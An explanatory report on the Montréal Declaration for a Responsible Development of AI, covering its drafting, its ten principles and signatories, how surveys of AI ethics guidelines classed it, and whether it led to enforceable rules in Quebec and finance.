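# Who signed the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI, and how critics judged it, 2018 to 2025

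## What the Declaration is and who signed it

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles for building and using AI. The Université de Montréal published it on 4 December 2018 with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body, and opened it for anyone to sign. The Declaration has no legal force. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "not binding", in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He likened it to the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's non-binding statement of research ethics.

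The first draft dates from a forum on socially responsible AI that the university held in November 2017. *The Montréal Declaration* (Bengio, 2018), an article for The Conversation, gives the date as 2 November. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who was then scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, sat on the drafting team. On the Declaration's official site, the organisers count from 3 November, when they launched "co-construction", the workshops and consultations that shaped the text. The draft had seven core values, according to *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, Sharing4Good's repost of the organisers' background note.

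Over 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part in some 15 workshops. Dilhac told the committee there were more than 20 public events over eight months from February 2018, but his count included seminars and other gatherings. Most took place in Quebec, with a few in Paris and Brussels. The organisers gave participants scenarios set in the near future and asked them to work out the ethical problems. A team of 18 people, 15 of them professors, wrote the final text, and the seven values became ten principles. *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino, 2018) gives the full account of the process.

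Bengio writes that about 500 people attended the launch at Montréal's Society for Arts and Technology. On the same day, Mila invited all citizens to sign the Declaration (*Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The two figures of 500 are easy to confuse, and neither is a count of signatories.

The organisers set themselves three objectives: to develop an ethical framework for AI, to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and to open a national and international forum on equitable, inclusive and ecologically sustainable AI. The principles, in a line each, are these:

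1. **Well-being:** AI must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
2. **Autonomy:** AI must respect people's autonomy and increase their control over their lives.
3. **Privacy and intimacy:** AI and data-gathering systems must not intrude on either.
4. **Solidarity:** AI must be compatible with the bonds between people and between generations.
5. **Democratic participation:** AI must be intelligible, justifiable and open to public scrutiny and control.
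6. **Equity:** AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
7. **Diversity and inclusion:** AI must not narrow social and cultural diversity or people's choice of how to live.
8. **Prudence:** everyone who develops AI must try to foresee harm and take steps to avoid it.
9. **Responsibility:** AI must not lessen the responsibility of human beings for decisions.
10. **Sustainable development:** AI must be environmentally sustainable.

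The order of the ten headings implies no ranking. The headings contain 62 numbered clauses (Dilhac rounded to 60 for the committee), and the organisers added 35 public policy recommendations. Some clauses are general enough for anybody to accept, such as the one requiring AI systems to help people improve their health. Others would be expensive for a company to follow literally. Under these, the code of every algorithm, public or private, must always be accessible to the relevant public authorities for verification; each category of service must offer a diversity of AI systems to prevent monopolies; and users' online activity should count as labour. One clause favours developers by treating it as unreasonable to blame the people who built or used a system for damage if the system had proved reliable and was used as intended.

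The Montréal Declaration (2018, PDF edition) addresses any person, organisation or company that wishes to take part in responsible AI development. Taking part includes building systems and writing rules for them, as well as contesting bad uses and alerting the public. The Declaration also calls on politicians to provide a framework for the digital transition. An organisation can therefore sign without ever having worked on an AI system, which accounts for a good part of the list of signatories.

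### What a signature is

The Montréal Declaration's signing page, *I sign the Declaration*, lets a person sign as a citizen or on behalf of an organisation or company. The page sets no conditions on size, country or line of business. An organisation's public entry lists its name, type, mission and address, along with the name and title or position of the person who signed. Mila's entry in the Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* is typical.

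It is less clear what signatories promise, because the page contains no pledge such as "we undertake to", sets no deadline and doesn't mention reporting back later. The closest it comes is a line thanking signatories for their "commitment to responsible AI development". Dilhac described the Declaration to the committee as a list of principles that those who develop AI should commit to respecting. On that reading, signatories publicly endorse the ten principles and decide for themselves how to act on them.

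A hospital, a software firm and a notaries' association all endorse the same principles, but few of the clauses indicate which of the three has to act. About half of the 62 clauses have AI systems, or their development, use or hardware, as their grammatical subject, and state what these must or must not do. Others give rights to individuals or set conditions for code and decisions. The prudence principle is an exception because it places a duty on every person involved in AI development. Another is a clause on sustainable development that calls on "public and private actors" to support environmentally responsible AI.

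It is not entirely clear which text people sign, because the English version on the official site differs from the 2018 PDF. Under autonomy, the site repeats the clause against imposing a lifestyle on people and omits the PDF's clause forbidding public institutions to use AI to promote or discredit a particular conception of the good life. The site's preamble also repeats one paragraph and omits another. These look like pasting errors, but a government agency that read the principles on the site before signing would have missed a clause that applies directly to it. The drafters also called the Declaration an "open guidance document" and expected to revise it as the technology changed, so signatories in 2018 were endorsing a text that its drafters considered provisional.

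The organisers do not ask on the signing page for proof that a person may commit an organisation, and the public entries have no place to record such proof. Nothing on these pages indicates that anyone checks this.

Signing the Declaration has some use as publicity. When the consulting firm Levio announced that it had signed the Canadian government's voluntary code on generative AI, it cited its earlier signature of the Declaration as evidence of a serious approach. Levio described that signature as a commitment at the municipal level, although the Declaration is a university's text with signatories on several continents.

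### Who is on the lists

The organisers keep separate lists of the citizens and organisations that have signed, but give a total only for organisations. The signing page, Mila's launch notice and the Montréal Declaration (2022) notice of a four-year activity report give no figure for individual signatories. There seems to be no published figure anywhere, so any statement about how many people have signed is a guess.

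The Montréal Declaration's list of organisations had 306 entries by December 2025 and the same number in 2026. An older copy of the list has 277 entries and most likely dates from September 2024, although one date stamp is a year later. If the earlier date is right, organisations were still joining at about two a month six years after the launch.

Educational institutions are prominent among the signatories. They include the Université de Sherbrooke, Bishop's University, the University of Waterloo, the French business school SKEMA and several of Quebec's public colleges. The research institutes include Mila, the Montréal data science consortium IVADO and an AI centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The public bodies include the City of Montréal, the National Research Council of Canada and two Quebec regulators: the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), which supervises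 finance, and the Commission d'accès à l'information, which oversees privacy. The regulators' signatures are curious because the Declaration adds nothing to the legal powers they already have.

Several of Quebec's professional orders, the bodies that govern the regulated professions, signed the Declaration, including those for notaries, land surveyors, physiotherapists, medical technologists and human resources advisers. The Quebec Liberal Party also signed and is listed as a government institution. The companies that signed include the AI firms BrainBox AI, which makes controls for heating and cooling in buildings, and Imagia, which worked on medical imaging, as well as Hexoskin, which makes sensor-equipped clothing, and Pomerleau, a large construction company.

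A count of three pages of the Montréal Declaration list, with 25 entries each, gives a rough idea of the proportions. They are pages 1 and 6, and page 11 in the French version, *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*.

| List page | Entries | Private companies | In Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12 | 18 |
| 6 | 25 | 13 | 19 |
| 11 | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 75 | 38 | 50 |

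About half of these signatories are private companies, and two thirds are in Canada. Adding a fourth page of the Montréal Declaration list, with 14 companies and 15 Canadian entries, barely changes the proportions. Of the resulting 100 entries, 52 are companies and 65 are Canadian. France is second with 14, and the other 21 are in countries including Mexico, Benin and Indonesia. The Canadian count includes one firm on page 6 of the list that gives its country as "Montréal". The company count combines entries labelled "Entreprise privée", "Private Sector" and "Private company".

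These four pages are not a random sample. The entries seem to be listed in order of arrival. An older copy with 277 entries runs in the opposite direction, and the same names appear in it at almost the same distance from the oldest entry. Page 1 is an exception. It runs alphabetically from ADZ to Interset, as if the organisers had entered a first batch together. On the two pages that seem to be earlier, 37 of the 50 entries are Canadian, compared with 28 of 50 on pages 4 and 11, which seem to be later. If that order is right, the share of Canadian signatories may have fallen over time, though pages of 25 entries are only weak evidence. The share of private companies hardly changes.

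### What an entry proves

Some of the people who signed for organisations held posts that let them speak for those organisations. One of Mila's directors signed for Mila. The founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, signed for the institute (Montréal Declaration list), and the executive director of the Montreal Institute for Genocide and Human Rights Studies signed for that institute (Montréal Declaration entry form).

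The Montréal Declaration list shows a postdoctoral researcher signing for McGill University, and the field for the organisation's mission reads "AI ethics researcher", which describes a person's job rather than a university's purpose. A postdoctoral researcher does not ordinarily have the power to commit a university to anything, so the researcher most likely wanted to support the Declaration as an individual and chose the wrong option. Yet the organisers show McGill among 15 featured signatories at the top of the page, beside the City of Montréal and the AMF. McGill's leadership may have endorsed the text by some other route, but this entry is not evidence that it did.

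Trent University, in Ontario, is a similar case. A student filed its entry in the Montréal Declaration list and classed the university as a "Cooperative". Both entries are still on the public list, and one was promoted to the top of it, which suggests that nobody checks the signer's position against the name of the institution.

The list also contains duplicates. A Canadian company appears as both "Prologue AI" and "Prologue.AI", and the Swiss foundation impactIA has two entries that differ only in capitalisation. Another entry gives only "Prof" as its name and Morocco as its country. Because of the duplicates, the 100 entries on the four pages represent at most 98 organisations. The full figure of 306 counts forms sent in, and is probably slightly higher than the number of organisations.

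The list of signatories includes the "Embassy of the Republic of Užupis to Munich". Užupis is a district of Vilnius whose artists declared it an independent republic on April Fools' Day 1997, and no state recognises it. The embassy appears on page 1 as a non-profit organisation in Germany, directly below the National Research Council of Canada. The Declaration is open to everyone, and the embassy may have signed sincerely, but measuring institutional support by the length of the list gives both entries the same weight.

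An entry on the list proves only that somebody filled in the form under an organisation's name and that the organisers did not remove it. To judge whether the organisation itself decided to sign, a reader has to open the individual entry and see who signed. Independent testimony is scarce. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023) contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and obtained about ten interviews.

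### The large technology companies

The 100 entries on the four pages do not include Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, OpenAI or Anthropic. Nor do they include Element AI, the best-known AI company in Montréal in 2018. Any of these companies could be among the other 206 entries, so the sample cannot establish that they did not sign.

The featured signatories offer weaker evidence. The organisers chose 15 names to show at the top of the list, and Imagia is the only commercial AI developer among them. The organisers would probably have featured Google or Microsoft if either had signed, so the absence of both weakly suggests that neither did. But the organisers may have preferred to feature local and public institutions.

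Joëlle Pineau, who directed the Montréal AI laboratory of Meta (then called Facebook) and also taught at McGill, was one of the 18 drafters. Her role in the drafting did not make Meta a signatory. Bengio was also on the drafting team, but Mila counts as a signatory because it has its own entry.

Some of these companies did join other voluntary schemes. Element AI announced in 2017 that it had joined the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Apple, Google and DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had founded to work out good practices for the industry. The Government of Canada's *Plus d'organisations adoptent le code de conduite volontaire en matière d'IA* records that IBM later signed the federal code on generative AI, which Levio also signed. The code and the Declaration have separate lists of signatories, so IBM's signature on the code is not evidence of whether it signed the Declaration.

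## How surveys of AI ethics guidelines classed the Declaration

By 2019, companies, governments, universities and professional bodies had published so many statements of principles for building or using AI that researchers began to catalogue them, sorting them by features such as issuer, country, date and content. Several of these surveys include the Declaration. Inclusion shows only that the compilers found the document and that it met their criteria.

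Those criteria can be very permissive. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), compiled by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decision-making, includes a New York Times item called "Seeking Ground Rules for A.I." and the design principles of the Republic of Užupis, whose Munich embassy signed the Declaration. AlgorithmWatch warns that its categories are not suitable for judging the quality of a document's ethical positions. Inclusion in such a list is not an endorsement, and it is not evidence that anyone acted differently because of the document.

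### Eighty-four documents and eleven principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to know whether a global agreement on ethical AI was emerging. Scholarly databases do not index guidelines, so the three researchers, all at ETH Zurich, searched the web:

- Four web pages that already listed AI guidelines yielded 27 eligible documents, not counting duplicates.
- Google searches for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", yielded 28 more. The team followed every link in the first 30 results for each phrase and then screened another 1,020 results.
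- References in the documents found so far led to 17 more.
- The team added 12 recent documents by hand, up to 23 April 2019.

The survey included 84 documents. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, deal with AI or a close equivalent such as algorithms, and express an ethical stance. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers spoke. They left out legislation, official standards, academic articles and blog posts. A document could qualify whether or not anyone had adopted or followed it.

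Companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Nine came from academic and research institutions, including the Université de Montréal. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third of the documents. The Declaration was the only Canadian entry. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of languages may have skewed the collection towards English.

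One researcher then tagged every relevant passage with a short code. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these into eleven principles and counted the documents in which each appeared, so a passing mention counted as much as a chapter. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

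Jobin and colleagues found that documents counted under the same principle differed widely over what it means, why it matters, whom or what it concerns and how to put it into practice. Under transparency, some called for the disclosure of source code, and others for the disclosure of a system's limitations or possible impact. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Sixty documents included responsibility, but few defined it, and they variously assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or industry.

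The principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that removing bias from a system may require larger and more varied datasets, while respecting privacy means giving people more control over their data. The Declaration's equity principle requires developers to train systems so that they do not reproduce discrimination, and its privacy principle requires that every person have extensive control over the collection and use of their personal data. Its drafters advise that, as a general rule, one principle's field of application sets the limits of another's. A hospital with a biased diagnostic system would still have to work out the trade-off itself.

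### Which version the surveys read

The supplement to the survey by Jobin and colleagues lists the "Montréal Declaration: Responsible AI". It names the Université de Montréal as issuer, classes the university as an academic and research institution, and gives the audience as the public, developers and policy makers. The team found the document through one of the four pages of links. The listed publication date is 3 November 2017, thirteen months before the final text came out.

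Jobin and colleagues most likely coded the draft. Besides the date, the evidence is that they quote the Declaration as calling for AI to benefit "all sentient creatures", where the final text has "all sentient beings". *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had quoted the "creatures" wording on 26 November 2018, eight days before the launch of the final text, so it presumably comes from the draft. But Jobin and colleagues accessed the Declaration's web page on 21 February 2019, when the final text was already public. The page may still have shown the draft, or they may have worked from an earlier copy.

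The version matters because solidarity and sustainable development became principles only in the final text. The draft's seven values were well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Jobin and colleagues counted six documents that mention solidarity, and they cite six when they discuss it: one each from a global union federation, the South Korean government, a Finnish ministry and the group Women Leading in AI, and two from European Union expert groups. The Declaration is not among them, and they don't cite it in their passages on sustainability either. Their citations may be selective, so a missing one proves little by itself, but the six documents they cite for solidarity account for their full count, which should have been seven with the final text.

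Floridi and Cowls (2019) also worked from the 2017 text in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They compared six documents and reduced their 47 principles to five. Four are the standard principles of bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added "explicability", which covers whether people can understand how a system works and who is answerable for it.

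Unlike the two inventories, Floridi and Cowls selected documents for their standing, taking only "highly reputable" ones from authoritative organisations with at least national scope. Their choice is therefore a modest compliment to the Declaration, or at least to its draft. But they describe the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, as the only one of the six issuers to defend solidarity. That fits the draft, but by the time their article appeared, the Declaration had included a solidarity principle for over half a year.

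Some of the favourable comment comes from an interested party. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a signatory that had taken part in the consultation, favoured the Declaration in its summary of work by Schiff and colleagues on public participation in AI ethics documents.

### The ten principles against the eleven

Jobin and colleagues do not publish which principles they found in each document. Applying their eleven categories to the Declaration's final text gives roughly the following result.

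| Category in Jobin and colleagues | Documents (of 84) | Closest principle in the Declaration | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Democratic participation | Partial |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Equity; diversity and inclusion | Close |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Prudence | Close |
| Responsibility | 60 | Responsibility | Partial |
| Privacy | 47 | Privacy and intimacy | Close |
| Beneficence | 41 | Well-being | Close |
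| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Autonomy | Close |
| Trust | 28 | None | Preamble only |
| Sustainability | 14 | Sustainable development | Close |
| Dignity | 13 | None | None |
| Solidarity | 6 | Solidarity | Same word, mostly different content |

The ten principles cover nine of the eleven categories, including sustainability and solidarity, which Jobin and colleagues considered underrepresented. They were particularly concerned about sustainability because AI needs so much computing power and energy. The Declaration's requirements on sustainability are fairly specific. Hardware and data centres must aim for the greatest energy efficiency, produce as little electronic waste as possible and limit damage to biodiversity, from the extraction of raw materials to disposal.

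Solidarity is a much weaker match. The documents in the survey used the word mostly about jobs, calling for a strong social safety net and for sharing the gains from AI. The Montréal Declaration's solidarity principle is mainly about personal relationships. Under it, AI should not replace people in work that depends on good human relationships, health care systems must take account of a patient's ties to family and staff, and developers should not encourage cruelty towards robots that resemble people or animals. Only the last of its six clauses, on sharing individual and collective risks more equitably, is close to the survey's meaning. Counting the documents that mention solidarity would therefore overstate how much they agree.

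The Declaration's responsibility principle only partly matches the survey's responsibility category. The category covers accountability and liability, and the surveyed documents differed on whether AI could be held accountable as a person is. Under the Declaration, only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations. But two of the principle's five clauses concern who makes the decision. A human being must make the final decision on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, "where time and circumstance permit", and a decision to kill must always be made by a human being.

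The democratic participation principle goes well beyond transparency. It requires that people affected by a decision get a justification they can understand, of the kind they would demand from a human decision-maker. It also holds that citizens should be able to deliberate on the objectives and limits of public AI systems that significantly affect their lives. Jobin and colleagues filed their code for public deliberation and democratic processes among the means of achieving ethical AI, so it isn't in their count of principles. Their table therefore has no category for the part of the Declaration closest to its origins in public workshops.

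The Declaration has no separate principle for trust or dignity. In the PDF edition, the preamble includes the hope that the principles will lay the foundation for social trust in AI systems, but the English website omits this line. Jobin and colleagues coded passages as well as headings, so the line might have been enough for them to count the Declaration under trust. The word "dignity" does not appear in the preamble or the 62 clauses.

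### AlgorithmWatch's label

AlgorithmWatch, which launched its inventory of AI ethics guidelines in 2019, was more interested in whether issuers can enforce their guidelines than in the content. In its early findings, coalitions or institutions such as universities develop most of the frameworks and then invite companies and individuals to sign, a description that fits the Declaration well. AlgorithmWatch found only three or four examples with any sign of oversight or enforcement.

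In April 2020 it revised the inventory and gave each document one of three labels, which AlgorithmWatch defines as follows:

- **Binding agreement:** the issuer has means or processes to penalise breaches, such as a certificate it can revoke or an ethics board with at least the power to question a company's decision.
- **Voluntary commitment:** an organisation or individual agrees to comply with clear guidelines that do not specify what happens if it fails to.
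- **Recommendation:** the issuer addresses other parties, or demands measures that it cannot carry out itself.

AlgorithmWatch's inventory lists the Declaration under "Université de Montréal", Canada, 2018 and academia, and classes it as a "voluntary commitment". The year suggests that AlgorithmWatch, unlike Jobin and colleagues, used the final text. About 40 entries in the inventory are classed as voluntary commitments, roughly half of them from the private sector, while more than 100 are classed as recommendations.

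The label is right about consequences, because the Declaration specifies none, but it fits less well on agreeing to comply, because the signing page contains no explicit pledge. Much of the text also reads like a recommendation, with demands on public authorities and whole industries that the university could not carry out. AlgorithmWatch classed the Toronto Declaration, a text on machine learning and discrimination by Amnesty International and Access Now, as a recommendation. It probably put the Montréal text in the other category because of the signatures. Leonard Haas and Sebastian Gießler, who did the classifying, acknowledge that the many hybrids make it hard to assign documents to categories.

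Haas and Gießler's *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020) reports that only ten of the more than 160 documents in the inventory, about 6%, had practical enforcement mechanisms. The Declaration lacks enforcement, as do nearly all the other guidelines.

The archived list has only eight entries labelled "binding agreement", not ten, and AlgorithmWatch does not explain the difference. Two of the eight are Canadian: the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and a National Research Council statement on research ethics. The council also signed the Declaration, which contains no sanctions.

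The size of the inventory is uncertain too. Its search page gives a total of 167 guidelines and its background page 173, though both are dated April 2020 and neither explains the difference. A hand count of the archived list comes to about 157. At least three documents appear twice, including a French government strategy listed under two issuers, so the removal of other duplicates may explain part of the gap. Ten enforceable documents are about 6% of any of these totals.

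AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions to its inventory in April 2024. It had no dedicated funding for the work and had failed to get outsiders to maintain the list. The list remains online as an archive. It was last updated in April 2020, so the Declaration's label dates from then or earlier.

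## The objection that nobody enforces the principles

The Declaration specifies no consequences for a signatory that ignores it. The argument that signing it is therefore ineffective has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Signing creates no duty that anyone checks.
2. Promises that nobody checks rarely change conduct when the change is expensive.
3. So signing changes little.

The conclusion applies only to signing the Declaration. People who write laws or build AI systems could still have used the text, and the drafters' defence of it rests largely on that possibility.

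### Whether anyone checks

Signatories do not have to report what they have done, and the Declaration names no body to hear complaints against them. AlgorithmWatch's count of enforcement mechanisms showed that such gaps are normal in AI ethics guidelines.

The main trouble with the Declaration is the lack of enforcement, not the broad wording. Engineers and lawyers also work under broad ethical principles, but they need a licence to practise, and officials examine complaints against them and can impose penalties. The officials' rulings also help to settle what a vague duty means in a particular case. Nobody gives such rulings on the Declaration. For example, its clause reserving important decisions for human beings applies only where time and circumstances permit, so a signatory that has stopped reviewing such decisions can conclude that time did not permit it.

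The professional orders among the signatories can discipline their members. One organisation that Bretel interviewed was probably one of these orders. It described communicating with members and inspecting them, which can lead to requests for an investigation into breaches of professional ethics. But an order presumably gets these powers from the laws on its profession. Signing the Declaration did not add to them, and nobody can discipline the order itself for neglecting the ten principles.

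Journalists or employees could do some of a regulator's work by publicly holding signatories to what they had endorsed. But few clauses specify who has to act, so it is hard to show that a particular signatory has broken one. The objection's premise that nobody checks compliance is therefore sound.

### Whether unchecked promises change conduct

The main evidence on what signatories did comes from a study by Alexandre Bretel, a doctoral student in AI ethics at Grenoble and the Sorbonne. He set out to find what real impact the Declaration had had on organisations involved in AI, particularly in Quebec. Between 18 September and 11 December 2023 he interviewed the ten or so signatory organisations that agreed to take part, asking why they had signed, how they put the responsibility principle into practice and what they thought of the other principles. He also searched company websites and other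 documents.

His report summarises eleven answers on responsibility, one for each interview. A few describe definite practices:

- One organisation had an ethicist supervise its project from design to market launch.
- Another, in the social economy, relied on collective governance, with one vote per person regardless of capital and a board elected by the community.
- A third thought it should show users something of the AI model's reasoning so that they could draw their own conclusions. It wanted user and supplier to share responsibility, and it hoped to avoid claims while being prepared for them.

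Appointing an ethicist costs money, so that practice is some evidence against the premise. But Bretel did not establish whether the organisation appointed the ethicist because it had signed, or signed because it already cared about ethics. The engineers on that project also delegated responsibility to the ethicist, although the prudence principle applies to everyone involved. One vote per person is normal in the social economy, and the organisation probably had that rule before it signed.

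Many of the other answers are opinions about what ought to happen. One respondent thought that young people should learn a sense of responsibility. Another thought that companies must not let their tools be used against human rights, citing China's targeting of the Uyghurs. No answer fully met the burdensome demand that public authorities be able to inspect the code of every algorithm. The closest was that models should be easier to audit and accessible to third parties, but this was an aim rather than a current practice.

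Bretel concluded that AI organisations were interested in responsibility but were still working out the ethical and legal issues they faced. Respondents often took "responsibility" to mean ethics in general, which he called a very particular interpretation. Many signatories had also read the Declaration as a general ethics charter and signed despite having little connection to computing. Some had signed after distressing experiences such as harassment, bereavement, plagiarism or identity theft. The objection's premise hardly applies to organisations with little connection to computing, because they had no costly AI practice to change.

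The study has serious limits. Bretel contacted nearly 150 organisations, and only about one in fourteen chose to give an interview. He reported what they told him without checking their conduct, and he did not compare them with organisations that had not signed. Dilhac, who led the drafting of the Declaration, was one of his three supervisors. The Université de Montréal helped fund the work, and Bretel carried it out at Mila, a signatory.

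Most of these limits tend to make the results look too favourable. Organisations that had acted on the principles were presumably more willing to talk about it, and respondents had little reason to play down their efforts to a researcher working with Dilhac. If even this group was still working out the issues five years after the launch, the organisations that did not reply had probably not got much further. That is a guess about some 140 organisations, though, and some may have had practices in place but no time for an interview.

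The organisation with the ethicist gave Bretel an argument for the premise. It said that ethics can act sooner than the law but has less power to compel. It suggested that ethicists were regulating new technologies for longer and longer periods because this was cheaper and more flexible for organisations.

Bengio, one of the drafters, also doubted that companies would restrain themselves. In his article on the launch, he wrote that researchers were developing algorithms to minimise discrimination, but that governments would have to introduce rules to force businesses to use them. That same month he presented the Declaration at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to RealClearPolicy's *AI Pioneer* (2019). Four months later he told the journal Nature that "self-regulation is not going to work", according to a Common Dreams (2019) report on his call for a government or international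 framework. His opinion doesn't prove the objection's premise, but it suggests that at least one drafter did not expect signatures to be enough.

### The reply that the text was meant to prepare the law

Bengio wrote in his article, under the heading "The solutions are political", that the Declaration's goal was to establish principles as a basis for new rules and laws, because existing laws did not always fit the new situations.

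Dilhac made the same argument to the House of Commons ethics committee in 2019, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He described the Declaration as a guide for standards, legislation and regulation, and said the next task was to turn its principles into industrial standards that would also affect how public administrations use AI. He expected the details to vary by sector, with different privacy rules for medicine and banking. His team was also trying to turn the principles into human rights for a digital society, and hoped to consult citizens across Canada about them. He told the committee that industry "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts, or the laws in place of parliaments.

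Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, told Innovating Canada that the Declaration's framework was important but had to evolve with binding norms, including potential sanctions for those who break them.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the text has no penalties, since a proposal for a law is not expected to provide its own enforcement. But it does little to show that signing has value. Legislators can borrow from a declaration that nobody has signed, and the 306 entries on the Montréal Declaration's list of signatories do not make its clauses easier to put into a statute. The answer also depends on whether some later guides and rules drew on the Declaration, as they should have if it was preparation for practice and law. The best evidence of that is a document that cites it.

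### Tools built on the principles

Several practical guides help people apply the principles. Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux wrote one of them, *Ethical reflection guide on AIS*, in October 2021 for Obvia, a research network on the social effects of AI. It is meant to help AI professionals and policy makers think through the ethics of AI systems, and its subtitle names the Declaration as its basis.

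In March 2022 the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal (CHUM), the university's hospital, launched a guide for people who develop or use AI in health care. The guide is also based on the ten principles, according to the Montréal Declaration's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration*. A hospital's guide can go further than the Declaration in at least one respect, because it addresses a known group doing a known kind of work. But the guide is still advice, and its publication does not show that any developer changed a system or any doctor stopped using one.

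The same page lists a teaching toolkit for Quebec's secondary schools and colleges, which introduces the Declaration's co-construction method and its future scenarios. In the summer of 2020, Mila and Algora Lab, Dilhac's research group, used the same method to run about 50 discussions for UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, with 611 participants from 54 countries. The participants discussed a text by UNESCO's own committee of experts, so the discussions are evidence of the workshops' influence rather than that of the ten principles.

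The Montréal Declaration's *Toolkit*, which describes its contents as based on the Declaration or inspired by it, includes the Canadian government's tool for assessing algorithms. The listing shows that the organisers find the tool useful for applying the principles, but it isn't evidence that the government used the Declaration to design it.

The organisers published a report on their activities from 2018 to 2022. According to their notice (Montréal Declaration, 2022), it lists the main outreach and implementation initiatives and future priorities. They prepared it after consulting the drafters, partners and signatory organisations. The notice mentions no audit of what signatories had done, and a list of initiatives compiled by the Declaration's promoters could not replace one.

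Discussion of how to put the principles into practice continued well after that. According to Bretel, some of the drafters met on 1 February 2023 to discuss how to apply the Declaration. An industry day on responsible AI in June 2024 included a talk on putting it into practice, which is listed in the contents of *Action IA* (2024), the participants' summary of the day.

### Whether binding rules followed

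The most ambitious federal attempt to regulate AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, never became law. The government tabled it in June 2022 as a comprehensive framework (Attard-Frost, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, 2025). It was part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The whole bill died on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General ended the parliamentary session at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request (DLA Piper, *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again*, 2025). To revive it, a government would have to reintroduce it and take it through three readings in each house (Blakes, *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament*, 2025). Even if the Declaration influenced the bill, none of its principles became law that way.

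Since August 2026, by contrast, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Quebec went further than the federal government in regulating its own public bodies. In December 2025 the province issued twelve principles for their use of AI, replacing a version from June 2024. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) addresses a problem the Declaration leaves open, because it identifies who has to act and gives an example of how a public body can justify its compliance with each principle. For security, the body can obtain a written opinion from its information security officer. For sustainability, it can assess its project's environmental impact and show that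 it considered the results when choosing the technology.

Some of the twelve principles resemble the Declaration's, including those on equity, responsibility and sustainability, but others do not, such as the one on digital sovereignty, which favours suppliers from Quebec or elsewhere in Canada. The document cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with its own AI principles, but does not name the Declaration. Many guidelines use similar headings, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the principles were borrowed from the Declaration.

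An instruction on generative AI that took effect on 5 December 2025 is stricter, and public bodies must comply with it by law. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) requires a privacy assessment for every such system, even one that seems to involve no personal information. Public bodies must also train staff before deploying a system and forbid them to put confidential information into public services such as ChatGPT. Public bodies had up to six months to phase the measures in. This document does not name the Declaration either.

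The instruction also repealed an earlier binding order. In 2025 the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique had told public bodies to stop integrating and testing generative AI assistants, and to stop buying licences for them (*Foire aux questions*, 2025). The Declaration's organisers have no power to stop a signatory's project, even temporarily.

### How far the Declaration reached in finance

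The best-documented case of the Declaration influencing a regulator is the AMF, Quebec's financial supervisor. The AMF signed the Declaration in November 2021 and published a report it had commissioned from Dilhac's team, with three recommendations for the AMF and seven for the industry. The recommendations build on an interpretation of the Declaration's principles for finance, according to the AMF's announcement (2021). The team had also held workshops with consumers. Louis Morisset, then the AMF's president, encouraged financial firms to consider the recommendations and pledged that the AMF would too.

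The AMF followed this up in February 2024 with a discussion paper, *Best practices for the responsible use of AI in the financial sector*, which sets out 30 good practices. One is to offer clear, reasonably priced alternatives to consumers who do not want an automated decision. In the paper, the AMF refers to its signature of the Declaration and presents the practices as a response to the 2021 recommendations. The regulator's guidance can therefore be traced to the Declaration, but the AMF said that none of the practices was a new obligation.

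The AMF's later guideline has more force. The AMF adopted it on 30 March 2026 under its statutory powers over insurers, financial cooperatives, trust companies and deposit institutions, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The text in the AMF's *Bulletin de l'Autorité des marchés financiers* (2026) calls for a member of senior management to be accountable for all of an institution's AI systems. Institutions should give each system a risk rating and record those with more than negligible risk in a central register. They should also explain AI decisions clearly and simply to the clients concerned. Most of these provisions use the word "should", and institutions may adapt them to their size and risks, but the AMF's *Guideline for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page states that institutions are responsible for adopting and implementing them.

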